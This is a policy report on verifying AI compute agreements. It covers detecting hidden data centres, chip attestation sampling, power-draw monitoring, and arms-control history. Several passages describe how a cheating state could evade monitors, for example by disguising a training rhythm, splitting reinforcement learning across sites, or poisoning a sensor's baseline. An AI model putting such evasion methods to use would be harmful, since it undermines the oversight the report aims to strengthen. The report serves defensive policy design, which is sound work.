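Heat and electricity use can show that a site is operating, which a picture of its roof cannot. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records can reveal this pattern, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have it too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. About 100 H100-equivalents draw 0.1 MW, and the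 United States has millions of ordinary customers with a similar load.

Electricity records are useful mainly when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small town deserves a closer look. However, the records belong to utilities, and a state that is cheating has a strong incentive to withhold them.

Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started up. Satellites can take such images without the airspace access that drones need. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite whose thermal images show details as small as 3.5 metres. Krawec thinks these images could probably show useful features of data centres, but this is a suggestion for research, not yet a tested method. Sensors on the ground can also detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment, but only from close to the site, so they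 can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

All of these signals come late because, apart from some testing, the chips draw little power until the project starts to use them. If a training run takes three days, an electricity bill at the end of the month arrives too late to give any warning. If the run takes nine months, the same bill could arrive with eight months left, which would be enough time for an inspection.

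### Researchers and whistleblowers

Evidence about a project's staff is the only signal that does not depend on the size of the building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Barnett argues that because there are so few, a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. Intelligence agencies could watch for hiring, unexplained departures, and payments to rent chips. Since a project needs researchers to plan its experiments, this evidence could appear many months before a large training run.

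Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, eight of which concern secret projects. They include interviews with researchers and officials, search warrants approved by an international judge, and sting operations against people willing to join or supply a secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Unlike spying, interviews and searches would need the state's consent.

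A researcher who disappears from public view may have joined a lawful military laboratory or just changed jobs. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into secret research programmes for the same reason they keep inspectors out of military data centres. Such a refusal looks suspicious whether or not there is anything to find.

Small experiments also leave few traces. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to go beyond existing models also needs larger tests, which are easier to detect.

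AI is weakening the evidence from staff movements. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement enters into force. A secret project could then use AI in place of some staff, leaving fewer people who might reveal it by changing jobs or talking to foreign diplomats.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. They could receive money, protection from reprisals, and asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

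How soon a whistleblower would come forward depends on how many people know and how likely each is to talk. Suppose 500 people know of a project and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 per cent. If each has only a 0.02 per cent chance, that falls below 10 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies between countries. The Soviet germ weapons programme had dozens of facilities, yet a defector revealed its scale only after more than 14 years. People can talk more safely in a country with a free press and weaker surveillance, so an agreement that relied on whistleblowers would give earlier warning of cheating by an open society than by a closed one. The closed state might like such an agreement, but its rival should not accept whistleblowers as a substitute for tracking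 chips.

### Training spread over many small sites

The signals from buildings all depend on the chips being in one place. Developers normally prefer to keep them together because chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data. In newer methods, known as distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, so the connections between sites can be much slower.

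In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this even if it raised costs by 30 per cent. Each site would have 5,000 chips, half the number that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

Much smaller sites might also work. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training on groups of chips just small enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft. In the simulation, the hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost rises so steeply because the method becomes less efficient with more sites. Rahman estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP spread out in this way would produce a model only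 about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under ideal conditions in a single data centre.

The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the simulation extrapolates by a factor of about 200 in its largest case. Rahman considers the finding that distributed training can cross the proposed limits to be solid, but says the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the violator has enough good training data, which favours the violator at that scale.

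MIRI, where Rahman works, changed its draft in response. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that states also be required to declare any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing speed, which made them attractive for small sites. The new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a model of leading size and require five times as many sites.

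MIRI argues that somebody would expose a hidden project that needed tens of thousands of sites. Inspectors would already have located most chips when the agreement began. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the project's organisers could hardly count on all of them to keep quiet. A challenge inspection at one site might also turn up evidence that led to the others.

This is a good argument against a secret run at the scale of the leading models, but it does not apply to a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run would cost less than $2 million and need few chips and few helpers, so a violator might well succeed. Governments that accept effective rather than perfect verification could tolerate the unremarkable model it would produce, as long as better algorithms did not make a run of that size dangerous.

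Spreading out the chips can also give the other parties more time. A violator with a fixed budget would have to run the chips for longer, and Rahman's analysis allows for runs of up to two years. Every extra month is another chance for a technician to reveal the project or for investigators to trace a payment. The violator could finish sooner by using more chips, but would then need more money, sites and people. Rahman finds that six-month runs would still far exceed the proposed limits, so the other parties should not count on having two years.

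Rahman considers the most effective countermeasures to be chip tracking, whistleblowers, limits on undeclared hardware and ordinary intelligence work, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, is more pessimistic. It cites Mueller's argument that AI runs on the same distributed computers as everything else, so governments would need total control over computing to govern it. It also warns that the physical signs of large training runs could fade within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

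Tracking chips from the factory would still work in that case because it does not depend on where the chips end up, but it cannot recover chips that have already disappeared. Barnett expects AI chips to keep spreading unless governments intervene, so a later agreement will probably start with more chips that nobody can find.

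## Signals from declared data centres

A government could also carry out a forbidden run on chips it has already declared. The other parties would know the site, but they would have only until the run ended to work out what its chips were doing. Under a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, that might be days or even hours. They would need outside checks, because developers' reports about themselves are no substitute, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

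Inspectors have six main ways to check. The delays for the audits in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it measures | Delay before a finding | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Number and location of chips | Hours with live cameras, otherwise until the next visit | Everything the chips compute | Usable now, if the state admits inspectors |
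| Records kept by the chip | Samples of the models in its memory | Days to months | Models and data, which stay on a jointly trusted computer | Needs more secure chips |
| Re-running declared work | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Days to months | As above | Feasible for ordinary use, harder for training |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | Days to months | As above | Designs and a one-rack pilot |
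| Power meters and probes | Amount and rhythm of electricity use | Seconds to a day in tests | Models, data and code | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Resident inspectors | Equipment, cabling and the operator's reactions | Hours | Models and data, but not the layout of the site | Usable now, if the state admits them |

### Counting the chips and limiting their connections

The simplest check is to count the chips in each data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who do this on site and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Tamper-evident seals would show at the next visit whether anyone had opened the racks. These steps would expose a state that moved declared chips to a hidden site, but they would not reveal whether the remaining chips were training a banned model or answering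 customers' questions.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the data that chips exchange during normal training. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would lengthen the breakout time from days to months, so much slower monitoring would be enough. Distributed training could get around this limit, so the links would have to be very slow and inspectors would have to check that nobody added cables.

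### Sampled training records

The idea of checking training through random samples of chips comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It works in five steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the AI model in its memory.
2. The chip stores a short fingerprint of the copy, known as a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
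3. The operator keeps the copy and a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
5. The operator supplies the transcript behind each fingerprint, and both sides check it on computers that they both trust.

The fingerprints are a form of attestation, a tamper-evident record of what a chip did. Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because each chip in a large run holds a piece of the same model. If the run uses a share *x* of the chips and inspectors sample *n* of them, the chance that at least one belongs to the run is

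1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run uses 1,000 of them, so *x* is 1 per cent. A sample of 100 chips has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one from the run, and a sample of 230 has a 90 per cent chance. The next table covers runs of other sizes. Its last column assumes that inspectors check eight chips a day, that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, and that any copy from undeclared training counts as a violation.

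| Chips in the run | Length of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Sample needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Chance of catching the run before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 2,302 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 230 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 22 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 | 3% |

A violator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors are less likely to pick one of its chips on any given day, but they have more days to do so. Using more chips helps the violator finish before it is caught, because most of the chips will not have saved a copy by then. If every chip saved a copy once a day, the 26 per cent would rise to 79 per cent. But the other chips in a run may have to wait while one of them saves its copy. If so, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every nine seconds, and lawful runs of the same size would be interrupted just as often.

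The detection delay depends on how often inspectors visit. If they checked all 240 of the month's chips in a single visit, there would be a one in ten chance of visiting during a three-day run. The fingerprints stay on the chips, so the inspectors would almost certainly discover the run, but on average about 15 days after it began. With a visit every three months, the average would be 45 days.

Shavit designed the scheme mainly to catch training runs within a month of their end, which requires few inspections. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check about 60 chips a year, or about 3,000 for a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

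These figures apply to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A copy saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could still have stopped in time. To get a warning before a run reaches the limit, Shavit suggests setting the inspection threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continuously.

The scheme also depends on chips that their owner cannot secretly alter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider records kept by the chip the most revealing of the technical methods, but also the hardest to secure. The owner physically holds the chip, and a rival may have designed or made it. Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies. If the flaw is in the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only fix, and Baker and colleagues estimate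 that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running declared work

A fingerprint is useful only if the transcript behind it is accurate. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would pick a few short segments at random. For each segment, they would start from a saved version of the model, repeat the next training steps with the declared data and compare the result with the next saved version.

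Training is difficult to check by exact repetition because small rounding differences make two honest runs gradually diverge. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is hard to achieve in training software built for speed, and proposes comparing the changes that each step makes to the model and accepting small differences. Ordinary use of a finished model is easier to check. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an inspector can reproduce the results of modern software bit for bit by knowing a few key facts about how the operator ran it.

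An operator might also invent a transcript that passes the test. Researchers have fooled the early methods, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. One remedy is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know which moments the chips will record.

Re-running declared work shows whether it took place, but an operator could declare that work truthfully and still run other work undeclared. Inspectors would therefore add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same time. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden run, none took place. The result depends on how precisely inspectors can measure the total, and electricity use is a poor measure of it.

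In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain that the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of arithmetic. An operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Re-running the declared work and imposing several other restrictions reduced the figure to 5.9 per cent.

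At a site with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9 per cent of peak capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six months, so this kind of accounting suits an agreement with a high limit much better than one with a low limit.

Network taps are another way to audit a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a device that stores a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor later picks some of the fingerprints, and the operator must produce the original data in a secure facility. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

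This device would make it harder to send a finished model out of the building unnoticed, which could delay the violator's advantage, but it would not reveal the training itself. The violator could still use the model on site, or someone could carry it out on a disk unless guards searched everyone who left. Taps between the chips could observe training more directly, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require redesigning the hardware around the chips.

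### Power measurements

Electricity use is a good guide to what kind of computing a data centre is doing, though a poor guide to how much. An outside meter can record it continuously without relying on the operator's chips or software. In a large training run, the chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second, whereas ordinary use has no such steady rhythm.

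Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the simulated electricity use of whole data centres. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods with openly conducted training. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the periods without a large training run.

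They then tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously, worked well. Its best version hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute stretches, but a monitor that combined the evidence over time still flagged 44 per cent of the runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. In a small experiment, hiding the training also meant that the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. With that much extra computation, a three-day run would take more than five and a half days, so a warning after one day would leave the other parties more than four days before it finished.

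The results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has checked its assumptions about ordinary use against real measurements. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, although a second meter on the battery would reveal it. The hidden runs in the simulation made up at least a fifth of the site's AI load. The signal from a run on 1,000 of 100,000 chips would be much fainter, so inspectors would probably need meters closer to the chips.

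In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings.

Their method has to learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing only the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

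The monitor's reliability then depends on the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making this recording, the monitor learns to accept training. In one test, after 90 seconds of training were added to 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor could not detect one kind of hidden run at all. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would not have noticed the problem. To prevent this, they would have to control the chip themselves while making the recording.

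### Training or ordinary use?

When a person uses a finished model, the chips calculate an answer and leave the model unchanged. In training, the chips also work out how each number in the model should change, and then change it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this last step is the easiest to recognise. Its speed depends more on the chip's memory than on its arithmetic, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

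An operator can make the dip rarer and shorter by training only a small add-on to the model and giving ordinary answers most of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught 48 to 88 per cent of cases of this disguise, depending on the model, when it had not seen the disguise before. A rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips' own sensors and caught only 43 per cent of cases of a similar disguise. An operator could also fake such readings, because its own software reports them.

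Reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at reasoning and at long tasks, makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts often takes most of the computation, and it is the same operation as answering a customer. The two hardware tests recorded simpler training methods, so they do not show how well a power sensor would recognise reinforcement learning.

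The operator could also do the two parts in different places. Suppose a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, spends 90 per cent of its computation on attempts. A declared data centre could generate the attempts while appearing to serve customers. The remaining 10²² FLOP of training would take 18 days on 16 H100s, few enough that the draft would not require the operator to declare them. Even a perfectly working power sensor at the declared site would detect no training, because the training would happen at the undeclared site.

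Inspectors would then have to look at where the answers go and how often the model changes. Shavit notes that chips could record the models they run in the same way as the models they train, so the fingerprints would reveal each new version. Network taps would record improved versions coming in and unusual numbers of answers going to a scoring program instead of to customers. But companies also update models for lawful reasons, and most of this evidence would emerge only in an audit. Reinforcement learning weakens the safeguard against invented transcripts, because an operator cannot commit in advance to training data the model has not yet produced.

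An agreement could reduce the problem by counting the attempts towards the FLOP limit and requiring operators to declare every change to a model in use. Inspectors would still need to know which answers were for customers, and that is much harder to tell from outside than whether a chip is training.

### Live monitoring and resident inspectors

Audits can deter violations and expose them afterwards, but detecting a training run of a few days before it ends requires live monitoring. So far, power measurement is the only technical method with evidence that it might identify training within hours. It does not prove a violation, because other work can produce the same rhythm in power use, including some lawful uses of AI such as processing large batches of requests.

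Inspectors who live near the site could follow up an alarm the same day by going to the racks, reading the chips' records and asking the operator what is running. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could then demand closer checks or a temporary pause. The operator's reaction would also be evidence, since an honest operator could usually resolve the matter quickly by showing what the chips were doing. Resident inspectors could also find out whether a silent sensor had failed or somebody had disconnected it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that external sensors would probably need continuous on-site supervision in any case.

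Inspectors alone would not notice a banned run, because there is little to see. They are mainly useful for protecting the sensors that raise an alarm and for shortening the time between an alarm and a reliable finding.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for power and similar signals combined with re-running computations. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, but that violators will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research progresses considerably. Their analysis covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so even all six layers together might be too slow for a run that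 takes three days.

Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods to need years of research. An exception they find especially promising is a tamper-proof processor attached to each existing chip. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. They also argue that governments in a hurry could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that rules for AI development in data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort.

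In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues distinguish three complementary ways for the United States and China to check each other's commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by these names, resident inspectors would fall under oversight, re-running declared work under proof, and monitored chips and networks under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues judge that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

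Some of that testing has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Tests of whole data centres are still only simulations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure a real training run on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

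## How much monitoring and how many false alarms to accept

Better sensors and more inspectors shorten the detection delay, but they also cause more false alarms and expose secrets. Before rivals can set up a warning system, they have to agree on how many false alarms and how much exposure they will tolerate, and they have often failed to do so.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agency uses satellite images to screen 10,000 buildings, of which five are hidden AI data centres. Its software flags 90 per cent of the hidden sites and 1 per cent of the ordinary buildings. On average it flags 4.5 hidden sites and about 100 ordinary buildings, so only about 4 per cent of the alarms are real. The share is this low, even though the software makes few mistakes, because ordinary buildings outnumber hidden sites by about 2,000 to one.

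| Screening method | Alarms | Real ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 104 | 4.5 | 4% |
| One check that catches every hidden site | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| One check with 0.1% false alarms | 14 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Two independent checks | 5 | 4.1 | 80% |
| Two checks that 20 ordinary buildings always fail | 25 | 4.1 | 16% |

Even if the first check caught every hidden site, the share of alarms that are real would hardly rise. Adding a second check with the same error rates, for example of electricity records, and raising an alarm only when both flag a site increases that share to 80 per cent. But the two checks together miss about one hidden site in five, up from one in ten with the first alone.

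The second check has to be wrong about different buildings from the first. A cryptocurrency mine can look like a data centre from above and also use power like one. If 20 of the 100 ordinary buildings are mines that always set off both checks, only 16 per cent of the remaining alarms are real.

Checking also takes time, which comes out of the response window. Suppose a state needs 13 months to collect 10,000 chips and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other parties need four months to notify each other, decide and respond. If they acted on the first alarm, they could afford a detection delay of nine months. If they check all 104 buildings first, they have less:

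| Buildings checked per month | Time to check all 104 | Response window left |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 months | 7 months |
| 26 | 4 months | 5 months |
| 13 | 8 months | 1 month |

If satellite images reveal the site in the fourth month, once its cooling equipment is in place, 26 checks a month are enough and 13 are far too few. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips, breakout takes little more than four months. The response alone would take nearly all of that time, leaving none for a second check.

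Inspectors can save time by starting with the most suspicious buildings, and they can clear many lookalikes once and for all in the first round. The parties can also accept more false alarms if an alarm leads only to a request for electricity records.

### Monitoring that exposes a state to attack

A state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If reassuring the other side takes more access than a state can safely give, the two states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

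In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches it. In each round an attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The first state complies if

*δ*·[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]·*M* ≥ *δ*·*λ*·*G* − *k*

Here *δ* is the discount factor and *k* is the cost of an attempt. *M* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the weapons than if the watching state caught and punished it. With invented values of *δ* = 0.95, *M* = 5, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the detection rate must be at least 12 per cent if an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, and at least 49 per cent if it has a 40 per cent chance.

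This is the minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the watching state has learned so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A faster breakout raises the minimum. It also lowers the maximum, because the watched state is more tempted to expel the inspectors and arm openly.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however slow the response to cheating. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. A pause in AI training, however, may leave a state worse off. In Gan's model, the follower catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted, so a leader that discovers cheating late in the pause may well regret having stopped.

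Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. In the 1990s, the visits Iraq obstructed were mostly to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers could limit battleships without inspections because nobody could build one unnoticed.

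Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. For the INF Treaty, the United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place and instead devised a sensor for a missile factory. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

The model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman note would make an agreement harder to sustain.

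### Where AI data centres fit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared attempts to control 24 weapons technologies and rated each technology on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and outsiders need more monitoring when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspection reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

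| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with light or restricted monitoring: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but states accept inspectors in their nuclear plants because the plants reveal little about their armed forces.

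Spacecraft are their most convincing example because the technology moved from one group to another. In 1967, when satellites had few uses and were easy to tell apart, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and both armies and companies relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Bad relations do not fully explain this, since the two countries signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making little progress. The ratings are still judgements, and the dead zone contains only five technologies.

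Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone, because nobody can tell what a system is for without studying its inner workings. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies to a training run regardless of its purpose. Under such a threshold, large data centres are moderately easy to distinguish, but sites below about 10 MW are still hard to distinguish.

Integration is high for both and will probably rise. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who measures a training run there could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A government could reduce this risk by moving its secret work to separate data centres, but a rival would then worry about what happened in them.

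### Three inspections or seven

In February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Inspectors were to visit the sites of tremors when seismologists could not tell whether an earthquake or an underground test had caused them.

Neither number had a firm scientific basis. The United States had started at 20, which *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified events. The Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

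It returned to two or three inspections in December 1962, partly through a misunderstanding. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials thought that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. Dean recalled saying eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. The next month, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, a Soviet diplomat argued that the American cuts proved the earlier figures had "no foundation".

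The underlying problem was false alarms. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that unidentified events might prompt as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. By February 1963 seismology had improved, and William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, expected only 40 or 50 such events. Foster told the CIA's director that intelligence might explain half of these, according to the director's notes in the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). This two-stage check, like the one for hidden data centres, would leave 20 to 25 events.

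A simple calculation illustrates the dispute between the two sides. Suppose 25 unexplained events remain, inspectors choose which ones to visit at random, and a visit always reveals a test if there was one. The second column is for a series of six tests, roughly the number American weapons scientists thought they would need to turn a new fusion device into a weapon of limited effectiveness.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six tests |
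|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 20% | 78% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% |

Three inspections would probably expose a series of tests, but even seven would usually miss a single test. Seismologists could estimate these chances, but their estimates could not settle how many inspections were enough. Under the standard of effective verification, that depends on whether one hidden test matters and how much risk a 58 per cent chance leaves.

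In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested a way around the deadlock. He pointed out that almost three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two or three that could be used only in those areas. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five or six ordinary inspections. But when the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections, and the treaty signed in August left underground tests legal.

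Khrushchev's motives fit the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." But the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a ban either, arguing that the United States needed to keep testing to stay ahead.

Nancy Gallagher, a historian of these disputes, gives such opponents a larger role. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she finds that states agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable monitoring will not cost too much. Opponents can exploit real technical difficulties to block the treaty. In her later work *The Politics of Verification*, she followed the American debate up to the Clinton administration and concluded that US assumptions about verification had made stable agreements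 harder to reach.

One such difficulty was that a state might muffle a test in an underground chamber. Daley recounts that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the chamber unnoticed.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful only because the trade-off is severe. If a state could safely accept thorough inspections, they argue, its rival's hawks would have nothing to complain about. This reply underrates opponents who dislike the limits themselves. For example, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control as such in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and a better sensor is unlikely to change their minds.

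Political change can also make an agreement possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can make a state uncertain enough about a rival's intentions to take a calculated risk on an agreement, with intensive monitoring if it had previously expected deception. The INF Treaty under Gorbachev fits that pattern.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that in AI these problems would make each other worse:

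1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The other side becomes less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. A stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI could speed up the loop because software that detects a banned training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of usage reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with satellite images and hiring records, when its next model is due. A state would have to consider what both current and future software could extract from the data its rival had stored. Meanwhile, better training algorithms would keep raising doubts about whether the threshold was still low enough.

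The loop is an extrapolation from nuclear history, and the 1963 talks fit it only in part. As seismology improved, the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven, though the Soviet Union did not accept even seven. Better monitoring can therefore also let a state settle for less access.

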